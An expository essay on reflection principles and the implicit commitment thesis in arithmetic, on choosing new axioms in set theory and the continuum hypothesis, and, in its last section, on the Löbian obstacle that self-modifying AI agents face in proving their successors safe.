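Reflection principles for a theory T are only as good as T itself, so suppose someone accepts T with good reason. According to the implicit commitment thesis, she is then also committed to statements in T's language that T cannot prove, such as Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. If the thesis is right, adding such statements is not arbitrary, because refusing them would conflict with her acceptance of T.

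In 2015 the philosopher Walter Dean named the thesis that accepting a theory commits one to more than it proves, but the idea is older. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, start from Feferman's 1991 version, that Gödel's theorems show how to generate ever larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, quotes a stronger version from 1988, in which reflection reveals what one "ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds". Philosophers disagree about whether this obligation exists and which reflection principles it would cover.

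### The argument from truth

The obvious argument for the thesis has four steps:

1. The axioms of T are true.
2. The rules of proof lead from truths only to truths.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, everything T proves is true.
4. 0=1 is not true, so T does not prove it.

This argument is correct, but by the second incompleteness theorem we cannot carry it out in T. It uses a notion of truth for T's sentences, and the third step applies induction to that notion. If we add both to PA, we can prove uniform reflection for PA. So the argument shows what follows from accepting T together with a theory of truth.

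In the lecture slides *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". He thinks people quickly accept a theory of truth along with their axioms, piece together an informal proof that the axioms are sound, and then forget what they added. Even if this is what happens, someone with a notion of truth has a reason to add Con(T). But that reason comes partly from the notion of truth, and someone without that notion might have no such reason.

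### Dean's objection

Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory cannot prove. He gives two examples of such theories.

The first is finitism, the view that mathematics should use only reasoning about finite objects that we can construct. William Tait argued in 1981 that finitist reasoning is exactly the reasoning that primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) allows. PRA has functions defined by simple step-by-step recursion, such as addition and exponentiation, and it allows induction only for properties that a computer can check for each number.

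Uniform reflection would take a finitist much further. Elementary arithmetic (EA) is weaker than PRA, but Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that EA plus uniform reflection for EA has the same theorems as PA. A finitist who accepted uniform reflection even for EA would therefore have to accept induction for properties that no computer can check.

The second example is Daniel Isaacson's 1987 thesis that PA captures the truths we can perceive directly from our grasp of the whole numbers, together with what follows from them. Goodstein's theorem and Con(PA) are also true, but we need further ideas to see this, such as infinite ordinals or the concept of a proof in PA. Someone who agrees with Isaacson can still accept Con(PA), but her grounds for accepting PA do not give her a reason to accept Con(PA).

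Nicolai and Piazza give a more extreme case. The mathematician Edward Nelson doubted that exponentiation always yields a number. A very weak theory suits this view, but adding uniform reflection for pure logic, with no axioms, makes it prove everything PA proves. If Nelson accepted that addition, he would have to accept that exponentiation always yields a number.

Colclough (2024) points out in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* that epistemic stability contradicts the implicit commitment thesis almost by definition. If someone can accept PA without any obligation to go further, then accepting PA does not by itself create one. Dean's examples, if they hold up, refute the claim that everyone who accepts a theory has such an obligation, but they don't show whether most people do.

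### Commitments that prove nothing new

Nicolai and Piazza defend a weaker thesis. They argue that everyone who accepts T is committed to a "semantic core", which they build in three steps:

1. Add a truth predicate to T's language, with the axiom "'φ' is true if and only if φ" for each sentence φ of the original language.
2. Add general rules for truth, such as "the negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true".
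3. Add the statement that all of T's axioms are true.

They do not extend T's induction axioms to the truth predicate, because they regard induction as a fact about numbers, not truth. This blocks the third step of the argument from truth. Graham Leigh proved in 2015 that, for theories like PA in their usual form, the core yields no new theorems in the original language. A finitist or a follower of Isaacson can therefore accept it. Any further commitments depend on her reasons for accepting the theory.

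The core does not support any of the reflection principles, not even Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. Limiting the thesis to the core makes it compatible with Dean's examples, but only by giving up the new arithmetical statements that made the thesis interesting.

The answer also depends on how we write the axioms, as Łełyk and Nicolai show in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories* (2022), which shares an author with the earlier paper. If we present PA as EA plus uniform reflection for EA, the statement that all the axioms are true becomes much stronger, and the core proves uniform reflection for PA. It is hard to believe that a person's commitments change this much when she switches between descriptions of PA that she can easily prove equivalent.

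### Uniform reflection from two weak rules

Łełyk and Nicolai propose two rules for what a justified belief in T commits someone to:

- **Invariance**: if EA proves that a simple computation turns every proof in another theory T′ into a proof in T, then believing T brings with it all the commitments of believing T′.
- **Axiomatic reflection**: if EA proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every number n, then believing T commits one to "φ(n) for every n".

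Neither rule is strong alone. If we adopt just one of them, we can still take the commitments of PA to be nothing more than its theorems. But together they give uniform reflection:

1. Choose a formula φ(x). For any numbers p and n, let R(p, n) be the sentence "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)".
2. T proves every such sentence. If p codes a proof of φ(n), then T proves φ(n), and R(p, n) follows. If p does not, T can check this by computation, and R(p, n) holds because its "if" part is false.
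3. Let T′ consist of EA and all the sentences R(p, n) as axioms. EA can verify step 2, so it proves that proofs in T′ can be turned into proofs in T.
4. By axiomatic reflection, believing T′ commits one to "R(p, n) for all p and n", which is uniform reflection for φ(x).
5. By invariance, believing T carries the same commitment.

Łełyk and Nicolai conclude that no theory is epistemically stable in Dean's sense. They argue that nobody can accept PA without a general idea of what its axioms are, and that this is enough for both rules to apply. They also argue that the rules preserve justification, so someone with a justified belief in T is justified in believing uniform reflection for T.

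The proof is correct, but a follower of Isaacson could reject the combination of the two rules. Axiomatic reflection seems harmless when she recognises the axioms at sight, as with the induction axioms of PA. The axioms of T′ are different, because she accepts each one only because T proves it. Together, the two rules in effect let her infer "φ(n) for every n" whenever she can show that T proves every case. Feferman had already shown that this amounts to uniform reflection, so she may feel that the rules assume what she denies. The proof is still useful because it shows that she has to reject one of two such modest rules.

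Cezary Cieśliński, whose work Łełyk and Nicolai discuss, starts from a weaker attitude than justified belief. On his account, to accept a theory T is to believe that there is normally good enough reason to believe each theorem of T. From axioms about such reasons, he derives uniform reflection repeated any finite number of times. But these commitments are provisional, since a person may have some other reason to reject a statement that would normally be believable.

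### Noticing what one relies on

Horsten defends a more modest claim. He describes how someone who fully believes PA, and has no mathematical beliefs beyond it, could come to know that PA is consistent:

1. She notices that she is disposed to believe each of PA's axioms, whatever formula appears in it, and concludes that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
2. She realises that if she ever derived a contradiction, she would have to give up part of PA. So she has been relying on its consistency all along. If she keeps her full belief in PA, she now also believes that it is consistent.
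3. She codes formulas and proofs as numbers, and sees that Con(PA) expresses what she has come to believe.

This does not give her an independent justification for Con(PA), but Horsten argues that she doesn't need one. She has no reason to think that PA is inconsistent, and any attempt to justify its consistency would rest on assumptions at least as doubtful. In such cases, he says, people are entitled to believe what they have been relying on, but only if they were already justified in believing the axioms. If someone follows a guru merely because she assumes he is holy, noticing that she relies on him does not entitle her to believe that he is reliable.

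Horsten supports only the consistency statement, and rejects Feferman's claim that someone who accepts PA ought to accept it. At the second step, she could decide to trust PA less instead. Horsten knows mathematicians who treat ZFC this way and doesn't think they are irrational. But he does consider it irrational to believe every axiom of PA without reservation while regarding a contradiction in PA as a real possibility.

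Halbach writes that he would not accept Horsten's "trick" in a logic exam in place of a proof of soundness. An examiner should insist on a proof, but Horsten is describing how a person's beliefs have to fit together, not offering a proof. Even on his account, reflection can lead her to weaken her old commitments as well as to extend them. But it cannot lead her to keep T and add not-Con(T), so Con(T) and not-Con(T) are still not equally acceptable additions to T.

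### Certainty and local reflection

Brauer (2022) argues in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that a stronger conclusion follows if someone is certain of a theory's axioms. He calls a statement mathematically certain for someone who has no mathematical grounds to doubt it, and philosophical worries about whether numbers exist don't count as such grounds. His example is Robinson arithmetic, whose axioms he thinks nobody has mathematical grounds to doubt.

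Suppose she is certain of T's axioms but doubts an axiom of local reflection, "if T proves φ, then φ". She must then have grounds for thinking that T might prove φ while φ is false. But if T proves something false, at least one of its axioms is false. Her grounds for doubt would then also be grounds for doubting T's axioms, and she has none. So she can be certain of local reflection as well.

She doesn't need a theory of truth for this, because the argument is about how her reasons for doubt are related and doesn't require her to carry out a proof. Uniform reflection would also require her to know that every number has a numeral, and Brauer takes no position on it.

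The argument implies that if a computer could list a theory's axioms, nobody can be certain that the theory proves exactly the mathematically certain statements. Anyone certain of that would also be certain that the theory is consistent, which the theory does not prove.

Brauer doubts that his argument extends to beliefs that are justified but less than certain. If it did, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, yet the mathematicians who trusted naive set theory before anyone found the paradoxes probably were justified. His argument therefore doesn't support reflection on a theory that people have good reason to believe but aren't certain of, and for many people ZFC is such a theory.

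Brauer also answers both of Dean's examples. Tait said that a finitist can check each axiom and each recursive definition of PRA, but has no general concept of a function, so she cannot recognise that PRA as a whole is valid. Brauer's version of the thesis does not apply to her, because it covers only people who accept a theory under some description, and she accepts every axiom without doing so. For PA, Brauer concedes that a creature could understand numbers well enough to accept the axioms without having the general concept of a proof. He therefore restricts the thesis to those who have this concept, which thousands of students acquire every year.

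This concession seems right to methodical doubters on both sides. Isaacson can say that the grounds for PA do not contain Con(PA), and Brauer can say that a person who also understands what a proof is needs no further evidence about numbers to accept it. Her reason for adding the new axiom is that she trusts the old ones and can think about them as a theory. That ability adds something to the axioms, but it does not favour a different extension.

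### A reasonable theory that reflection ruins

Halbach raises a different problem, which he calls the overthinking objection. Some theories that look reasonable become inconsistent if we repeat reflection. One of his examples adds to PA a truth predicate that also applies to sentences about truth. Under its axioms, for instance, a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not. The theory proves the same arithmetical statements as PA, and it also proves that logical reasoning preserves truth.

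We now apply reflection by adding the statement that everything this theory proves is true, and then repeat the step for each new theory. Every finite stage proves only true arithmetical statements, and so does the theory that combines them all. But applying reflection once more, to the combined theory, produces a contradiction. If accepting a theory commits us to every stage, including this last one, then anyone who accepts the original theory is committed to every sentence.

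One could reply that the theory was unreasonable from the start. Halbach asks what makes it unreasonable, given how natural its axioms are. The example does not threaten reflection on PA, because reflection on true arithmetical axioms never leads to falsehood at a genuine notation. But it shows that someone whose theory has attractive axioms and no false arithmetical theorems can still go wrong by trusting it repeatedly.

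### Using a theory without believing it

Some people use a theory as a tool without believing its axioms. A mathematician might doubt that infinite sets exist but use ZFC to prove theorems about whole numbers. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that such a person is still committed to more than the theory proves, though these commitments are weaker than those of someone who accepts it as a foundation.

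Suppose she relies on ZFC only for claims of the form "every n passes this check". If some n failed, a computation would show it, and ZFC could prove that too. So if ZFC is consistent, every claim of this form that it proves is true. She needs Con(ZFC) but not local reflection, which covers claims of every kind. Local reflection is a stronger assumption because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods of other kinds, as PA plus not-Con(PA) does.

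In practice she may need even less. Brauer mentions inconsistent theories whose shortest proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write down. Such a theory could be reliable for every proof that people can carry out.

### Stages that one can reach from within

Even if one step of reflection is reasonable, it remains open how many steps are. The completeness theorems of Turing and Feferman allow any genuine ordinal notation, even if nobody could know that it is genuine. In the late 1950s, Kreisel proposed the stricter condition that we may use a stage only after an earlier stage has proved that the ordering leading up to it is a well-order. Progressions that meet this condition are called autonomous. They exclude Turing's trick, which relies on a notation that no earlier stage has proved genuine.

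Starting from PA, the process works like this:

1. PA proves transfinite induction along standard orderings of every length below an ordinal called ε0, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. We may therefore repeat reflection along any of these orderings.
2. The resulting theories prove transfinite induction along longer orderings. A single step of uniform reflection already gives ε0 itself.
3. We may then repeat reflection along those orderings, and continue in the same way.

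How far this goes depends on what we add. According to Halbach, adding a new truth predicate at each stage, with induction for it, takes us much further than adding uniform reflection alone and makes every stage below the ordinal Γ0 available.

Γ0 is far larger than ε0, which is the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α. We can list all such ordinals as ε0, ε1, ε2 and so on, using ordinals as the numbers. Some ordinals equal their own position in this list. We can collect these in a second list, then form a third from the second in the same way. Γ0 is the first ordinal after ω that we cannot reach like this, even if the number of lists can be any ordinal we have already reached.

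This limit matters most for predicative mathematics, which accepts the whole numbers but lets us define a set of numbers only in terms of sets we already have. The sets therefore come in levels, and each definition may refer only to lower levels. Feferman and Kurt Schütte showed independently in the 1960s that if we may add a level only after proving that its ordering is a well-order, we can reach every level below the ordinal Γ0 but not Γ0 itself. They took Γ0 to be the limit of predicative mathematics.

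### Unfolding

Autonomous progressions still rely on ordinals, which are not part of what a person accepts when she accepts PA. Feferman's 1991 paper avoided them. He added a single truth predicate to PA and allowed induction for statements about truth. The predicate applies to sentences that contain it, but leaves some of them neither true nor false to avoid paradox. As Nicolai and Piazza explain, one version of this theory is as strong as the predicative levels below ε0. A version with an extra rule for substituting new formulas into old theorems is as strong as all the levels below Γ0.

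In *Reflecting and unfolding*, Cantini (2021) traces how Feferman then developed this approach with Thomas Strahm. In their unfolding programme, they ask which operations and properties, and which principles about them, one ought to accept if one accepts certain initial concepts and principles. For instance, someone who accepts induction accepts it for any property, including those she cannot yet define. She can then define new functions from old ones by recursion, and combine old properties into new ones with words like "not" and "for every number". If she has proved something about an arbitrary property, she may apply it to any of the new ones.

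In 2000, Feferman and Strahm showed that even a starting point of little more than zero, the successor operation and open-ended induction unfolds into a theory as strong as predicative mathematics up to Γ0. The definition of the unfolded theory does not use ordinals. In 2010 they started from finitist concepts instead and got a theory only as strong as PRA, as Tait's view would suggest. When they added a rule that lets the finitist use an ordering once she has proved it well-founded, the theory became as strong as PA.

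The programme can therefore accommodate one of Dean's examples, since a finitist who unfolds her concepts need not go beyond PRA. Isaacson's thesis is harder to accommodate. He accepts induction for every property expressible in the language of PA, but thinks that applying it to new vocabulary goes beyond arithmetic. He and Feferman would write down the same axioms but unfold them differently, so the axioms alone do not determine what one ought to accept.

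### Is Γ0 really the limit?

The mathematician Nik Weaver argued in 2005 that the case for Γ0 fails. A proof at one level that an ordering is a well-order gives us induction for the sets at that level. But to justify the next levels, we need induction for a different kind of statement, namely that each level along the ordering is legitimate. If a predicativist is not entitled to this second induction, she does not reach Γ0. If she is entitled to it because she understands in general why such steps are legitimate, she should be able to apply that understanding to the whole process and go past Γ0. Weaver then described methods he considers predicative that reach much larger ordinals.

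Another objection concerns the meaning of "predicative". Some constructive mathematicians allow us to define a set by rules that generate its members step by step, as Kleene's rules generate the ordinal notations. Theories with such definitions also go far beyond Γ0. Feferman and Schütte excluded these definitions because, to show that something is not in such a set, we may have to consider all sets closed under the rules, including the one we are defining.

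Halbach's doubt is more general. He thinks such results show how much we can prove with a particular resource, such as a truth predicate, rather than what was already implicit in accepting PA.

A defender of Γ0 can reply to Weaver that the predicativist understands each step only when she reaches it, and never has the general insight that would let her go beyond Γ0. This position is consistent, and much like Tait's view of the finitist. But it means that she cannot know she is entitled to every stage below Γ0, and that only someone who already accepts more than she does can say that she is.

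## Set theory: choosing axioms when reflection gives no answer

Someone who trusts ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, has a reason to add Con(ZFC). But ZFC also leaves open the continuum hypothesis (CH), a statement about how many real numbers there are, and trusting ZFC gives no reason to prefer CH to its negation. Set theorists have therefore looked for other reasons to accept new axioms. They have found good reasons for some axioms, but they still disagree about whether CH is true, and even about whether that question has an answer.

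### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. He later proposed the continuum hypothesis (CH), which states that no infinite set of real numbers has a size between those two. Gödel put the problem more simply in *What is Cantor's continuum problem?*, first published in 1947, by asking how many points there are on a straight line. If CH is true, the answer is the second-smallest infinite size.

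ZFC describes a universe of sets arranged in levels. The lowest level is empty, and each new level contains every set whose members all come from the level before. After infinitely many levels, we combine them and continue. The first infinite level contains the whole numbers. The next contains the real numbers, coded as sets of whole numbers. The one after that contains sets of real numbers, so it determines whether CH is true.

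Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC does not refute CH, if ZFC is consistent. He described a thinner universe called L, where each level contains only the sets definable from the level before. All the axioms of ZFC hold in L, and so does CH. In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that ZFC does not prove CH either. He invented a method called forcing, which extends a universe by adding new sets, and used it to add so many real numbers that CH fails.

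The philosopher Rudolf Carnap heard Gödel lecture on CH in 1940. According to van Atten and Kennedy, Carnap noted afterwards that sentences like those Gödel constructed in 1931 seemed different from statements such as the axiom of choice, which is part of ZFC. Koellner (2009), in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, explains one difference. If we learn that PA does not settle Con(PA), we can conclude that Con(PA) is true, because PA could refute it if it were false. But if we learn that ZFC does not settle CH, we can conclude nothing about whether CH is true.

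### Two kinds of reason for an axiom

Around 1939 Gödel expected set theory to split into rival systems, as geometry had split into Euclidean and non-Euclidean. By 1947 he thought that new axioms might settle CH, and he distinguished two kinds of reason for accepting one. An intrinsic reason is that the axiom follows from the concept of set, and an extrinsic reason is that it has fruitful consequences, such as solving many old problems at once or giving shorter proofs of known results. Gödel compared an axiom accepted for extrinsic reasons to a physical theory, which we accept because it accounts for what we observe.

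The axiom V=L, the statement that every set belongs to L, looks fruitful. It settles CH and nearly every other question that ZFC is known to leave open. Most set theorists reject it anyway, because it rules out many of the larger infinities they study.

The philosopher Penelope Maddy has developed the extrinsic approach into maxims that explain such choices, including "maximize interpretability strength", which Walsh (2021) discusses in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. One theory interprets a second if we can translate the second's sentences into the language of the first so that the second's theorems become theorems of the first. Set theorists who accept the larger infinities can still study L as a part of their universe, and everything that follows from V=L holds there, so their theory interprets ZFC plus V=L. But ZFC plus V=L is no stronger than ZFC, so it cannot interpret their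 theory if their theory is consistent. The maxim does not help with CH, because neither CH nor its negation makes ZFC stronger.

### Reflection in set theory

One intrinsic argument starts from the idea that the universe of sets is too large for any statement to characterise it. If so, any statement true in the whole universe should already be true in some level of it. Set theorists also call this reflection, but it differs from the reflection principles for PA, which concern what a theory proves.

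Simple versions of this principle yield two axioms already in ZFC, one of which states that an infinite set exists. If we also apply the principle to statements about arbitrary collections of sets, we get new axioms. The axioms of ZFC hold in the universe, so a strong form of them must hold in some level. The height of such a level is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that we cannot reach from smaller sizes using ZFC's operations. Axioms that assert that such sizes, or larger ones, exist are called large cardinal axioms.

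The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* explains that adding an inaccessible cardinal to ZFC lets us prove that some level of the universe of sets satisfies ZFC. Everything ZFC proves is then true in that level, which contains the same whole numbers as the rest of the universe. So every arithmetical sentence that ZFC proves is true, and in particular ZFC is consistent. In this case, unfolding the concept of set lets us prove everything that adding Con(ZFC) would, and more.

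But extending reflection in the natural way to collections of collections leads to a contradiction. William Tait found restricted versions that avoid this, but Koellner showed that they cannot refute V=L. Welch likewise notes in *Obtaining Woodin's Cardinals* (2015) that the classical reflection principles yield only large cardinals that are compatible with V=L. Since V=L implies CH, these principles do not refute CH, and we can show by forcing that they do not prove it either.

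The concept of set also may not support large cardinals at all. It seems to favour a universe that is as large as possible, but we could enlarge the universe by adding levels or by adding subsets within each level. Barton (2017), in *Large cardinals and the iterative conception of set*, argues that if forming subsets takes priority, some ideas of a maximal universe imply that large cardinal axioms are consistent but false.

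### What large cardinals settle

The best evidence for the stronger large cardinal axioms is extrinsic. Much of it comes from the problem of which sets of real numbers have a well-defined length. ZFC proves that some sets do not. Nikolai Luzin studied the projective sets, which we build from simple sets by repeatedly taking complements and projections. The projection of a set in the plane, for example, is its shadow on a line. In 1917 Luzin proved that the simplest projective sets all have a length, but by 1925 he thought that "one will never know" whether the others do. ZFC doesn't settle the question, and V=L implies that some of them have no well-defined length.

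Set theorists found an answer by studying infinite games. Two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and the resulting sequence codes a real number. The first player wins if this number belongs to a set A fixed in advance. Projective determinacy is the claim that for every projective set A, one of the players has a winning strategy. It implies that every projective set has a length. In the 1980s Donald Martin and John Steel proved projective determinacy by assuming there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, which are far larger than any cardinal classical reflection yields.

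Koellner gives several reasons to accept projective determinacy:

- Martin had already proved in ZFC that determinacy holds for a simpler class of sets, and projective determinacy extends the same pattern.
- Mathematicians later proved some of its consequences in ZFC alone, much as observations confirm a prediction.
- Apart from sentences like Gödel's, it seems to settle every question about projective sets that ZFC leaves open.
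- A stronger form of determinacy follows from theories that contradict each other, including one that implies CH and another that implies its negation.

Woodin proved that the stronger form of determinacy follows from a few of its main consequences, so even a quite different axiom with the same attractive consequences would have to imply determinacy too. According to *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2022), the case for these axioms is the strongest current example of an extrinsic justification.

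This case still depends on a judgment about what a good theory of the real numbers should be like. V=L also answers Luzin's question, without any large cardinals. People who prefer determinacy think that complicated sets should behave like the simple ones we understand. That preference is sensible, but it doesn't follow from ZFC.

### Do strong theories all point the same way?

The agreement about determinacy may be part of a larger pattern. Set theorists compare theories by consistency strength, and count T as at least as strong as S if a basic theory proves that if T is consistent, so is S. Logicians can construct pairs of theories that are not comparable, usually with sentences that refer to their own proofs. For example, they can find a sentence such that adding either it or its negation to PA gives a stronger theory, but neither of the two resulting theories is at least as strong as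 the other. However, any two theories that mathematicians study for other reasons, from weak arithmetic to the strongest set theories, seem to be comparable. Walsh quotes Steel's observation that such theories also agree more and more as they get stronger. Once they are at least as strong as ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals, the stronger of any two proves everything about the real numbers that the weaker one does.

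If this pattern is real, there is a natural direction in which to extend ZFC, at least for questions about numbers. Walsh hopes to explain the pattern with reflection principles for theories. He suggests that natural theories are equivalent, in a suitable sense, to the theories we get by repeatedly applying reflection to a weak theory. Natural theories would then fall into a single order by strength because the stages of reflection do.

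In support of this, Walsh describes a theorem he proved with Antonio Montalbán about computable rules for strengthening any sentence φ that we might add to a sound theory T. Such a rule is monotone if a stronger sentence never leads to a weaker result. One monotone rule is to add the statement that T plus φ is consistent. They proved that no monotone rule always adds something but always adds less than this one does. So, in a sense, the consistency statement is the smallest step we can take if we want a rule that treats all theories alike.

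This makes Con(T) look even less arbitrary, but the theorem requires the rule to be monotone. Volodya Shavrukov and Albert Visser found a rule that always adds less than the consistency statement and still gives equivalent results for equivalent sentences. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, also doubts that such results explain the pattern in set theory. When set theorists call "there is a supercompact cardinal" a natural axiom, they are not thinking of a rule for extending every theory.

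Hamkins suspects that the linear ordering of large cardinal axioms by strength may be an illusion. Many of these axioms can be ordered simply because set theorists devised them by strengthening earlier ones. Nobody knows how some others compare in strength, such as one supercompact cardinal and two strongly compact cardinals.

He also argues that set theorists' usual methods could not reveal a pair of incomparable theories. To show that S and T are incomparable, we need one universe in which S is consistent and T is not, and another in which T is consistent and S is not. Whether a theory is consistent is a question of arithmetic. Forcing and passing to thinner universes like L change which sets exist but not which arithmetical statements are true, so the universes they produce all agree on which theories are consistent.

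This explains why nobody has found incomparable large cardinal axioms, but not why set theorists have so often proved that two theories are comparable, even when they come from different fields. For instance, the claim that every set of real numbers has a length is consistent with set theory without the full axiom of choice if and only if the existence of an inaccessible cardinal is consistent. Hamkins accepts some prominent cases like this but thinks they are too few to establish a general pattern.

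### Why the continuum hypothesis is still open

Gödel hoped that large cardinals would settle CH as well. In 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that measurable cardinals, which are large enough to refute V=L, do not settle it. Forcing that is small compared with a measurable cardinal can make CH true or false, and the cardinal remains measurable afterwards. The same argument works for all the familiar large cardinal axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* notes the irony that Gödel's test case was exactly the point where his programme fails, since these axioms effectively settle all questions below the complexity of CH.

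If there are enough large cardinals, forcing cannot change the truth of any statement about projective sets. Hugh Woodin then looked for an axiom that would give the same stability to a slightly larger part of the universe, just large enough for CH to be a statement about it. He proved that if a certain conjecture is true, such axioms exist and all of them imply that CH is false. The most appealing one implies that the real numbers have the third-smallest infinite size, so exactly one size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers.

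But we can also use stability to argue for CH. Some statements have the form "there is a set of real numbers such that ...", where the rest is about that set and individual real numbers. If there are enough large cardinals, adding CH makes the truth of all of them stable, and CH is essentially the only statement of this form that does so. Koellner and Woodin also proved that if some axioms stabilised everything about a large enough part of the universe, other axioms would too, and would give the opposite answer about CH. Stability alone therefore cannot settle the question.

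Woodin later changed his mind about CH (Elwes 2011, *Ultimate L*). He began to look for a universe that is built somewhat like L but can contain all the known large cardinals. The axiom that every set belongs to this universe would imply CH and leave almost nothing open except sentences like Gödel's. The main conjectures behind this plan were unproved when Elwes wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rival axioms have the same advantages, and one of them implies that CH is false.

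### One answer, many answers or no definite question

Gödel believed that CH is either true or false, and that ZFC is an incomplete description of the sets. In searching for new axioms, Woodin also assumes that CH has an answer. The logician Rachael Alvir told Wolchover in 2026 that the independence of CH is very little evidence that it has no answer. Mathematicians often solve problems with radically new techniques, and she sees no reason why CH should be different. She may be right, but we would still need a reason to accept whatever new axiom or logic the new technique used.

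In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, Hamkins (2012) argues instead that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is true in some of these universes and false in others. He considers the question of CH settled, because set theorists already know in great detail how it behaves across them. On this view, an axiom that implied CH would describe only some of the universes, and people who prefer the others would not be making a mistake.

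More moderate pluralists accept only universes reachable from one another by forcing, and count a statement as true if it holds in all of them. On this view, determinacy is true, given enough large cardinals, and CH has no answer. Woodin objected that, if another of his conjectures is right, a computer could translate a broad class of questions about all the sets in these universes into questions about one limited part of them. It would be strange if the rest of the hierarchy added so little. But the objection depends on that conjecture, and a pluralist could still revise the definition of truth.

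Feferman denied that CH is a definite question. It is about all sets of real numbers, and he did not think the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is clear enough to give such statements a truth value. He could accept the proofs of Gödel and Cohen without believing in one universe of sets or in many. Koellner, who is more optimistic about set theory, admits that it is hard for the two sides to argue with each other, because each position is coherent.

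*More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025) reports that no extension of ZFC has become the new standard. Many of the proposed axioms are incompatible, so choosing one means giving up theorems that depend on another.

Koellner points out that CH can never have the kind of support that determinacy has. Forcing can make CH true or false without destroying large cardinals, so theories will not all agree on it, however strong they are. A set theorist who chooses between CH and its negation therefore needs a further standard for what makes a theory of sets good. Experts who accept the same axioms and proofs disagree about that standard.

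## Self-modifying agents that must trust their successors

Reflection principles have a practical use for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is safe. A logician who trusts a theory can move to a stronger one, but such a program can generally prove a successor safe only if the successor relies on a weaker theory than its own. Researchers have found several ways around this restriction, all with drawbacks. Most of their work keeps the agent's goal fixed and concerns only how the agent reasons, though a few papers deal with agents that can change their goals.

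### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the restriction in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent with that design can build a successor with the same design, like a tile repeated across a floor. Their agent has a theory T and a goal, and takes an action only when it finds a proof in T that the action serves the goal.

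Suppose such an agent controls a water tank, and its goal is that the tank never overflows. If it finds no proof that anything else is safe, it shuts the inlet for good. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, since it would then gain little from building one. So it has to reason from the successor's rule:

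1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe.
2. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every action the successor might take.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for actions that T already proves safe.
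4. Some possible actions, such as leaving the inlet open forever, are provably unsafe. A consistent T does not also prove them safe, so it does not prove the statement in step 2 for them.

The agent therefore cannot approve the successor, even though the successor would do only what the agent would do with more time. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also arises when the agent keeps running, because it has to rely on proofs it will find later. As Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent's future self is just another part of its environment.

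Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine has to check the proof line by line before acting on the report, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

We could allow the machine to act whenever it proves that a proof exists, but this doesn't cover every case. It might prove "either b is safe, or T proves that b is safe" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that T proves A(n) for every number n, and still be unable to prove "A(n) for every n". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory always allows this inference. Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing PA does. Let A(n) be the claim that n does not code a proof of 0=1 in T. If n codes no such proof, T can prove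 A(n) by computation. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). T can prove that this argument holds for every n, so the inference would let it prove "A(n) for every n", which is Con(T).

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the obstacle outside arithmetic too, in the usual logics of knowledge. These logics assume that whatever people know is true and that they always know what they know, which leads to a contradiction once the logic can express sentences like "I do not know this sentence". Ahrenbach avoids the contradiction by dropping the second assumption. This seems right for people, who forget and overlook things, but a program that can read its own memory can usually find out what it knows.

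### Each generation weaker than the last

An agent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory. Let T(0) be PA plus a description of the tank, and let T(n+1) be T(n) plus Con(T(n)). Then an agent using T(3) can approve a successor that will act only on proofs in T(2).

If a computer can work out the state of the tank at any moment, then "b never causes an overflow" has the form "every n passes this check". A consistent theory that contains PA proves only true claims of this form, so if T(2) is consistent, every action it proves safe really is safe. T(3) includes Con(T(2)) as an axiom, so the agent can complete this argument and approve the successor.

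The successor can approve an agent that uses T(1), and that agent can approve one that uses T(0). After three generations, the last agent's theory has no theory below it in the sequence. This agent can do less than the first because it lacks three of the first agent's axioms.

Starting at a higher stage only delays the end of the chain of successors, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent that uses Tω, which combines all the finite stages, can approve a successor at T(1000) or T(1,000,000), but it has to pick some finite stage, and from there only finitely many steps down remain.

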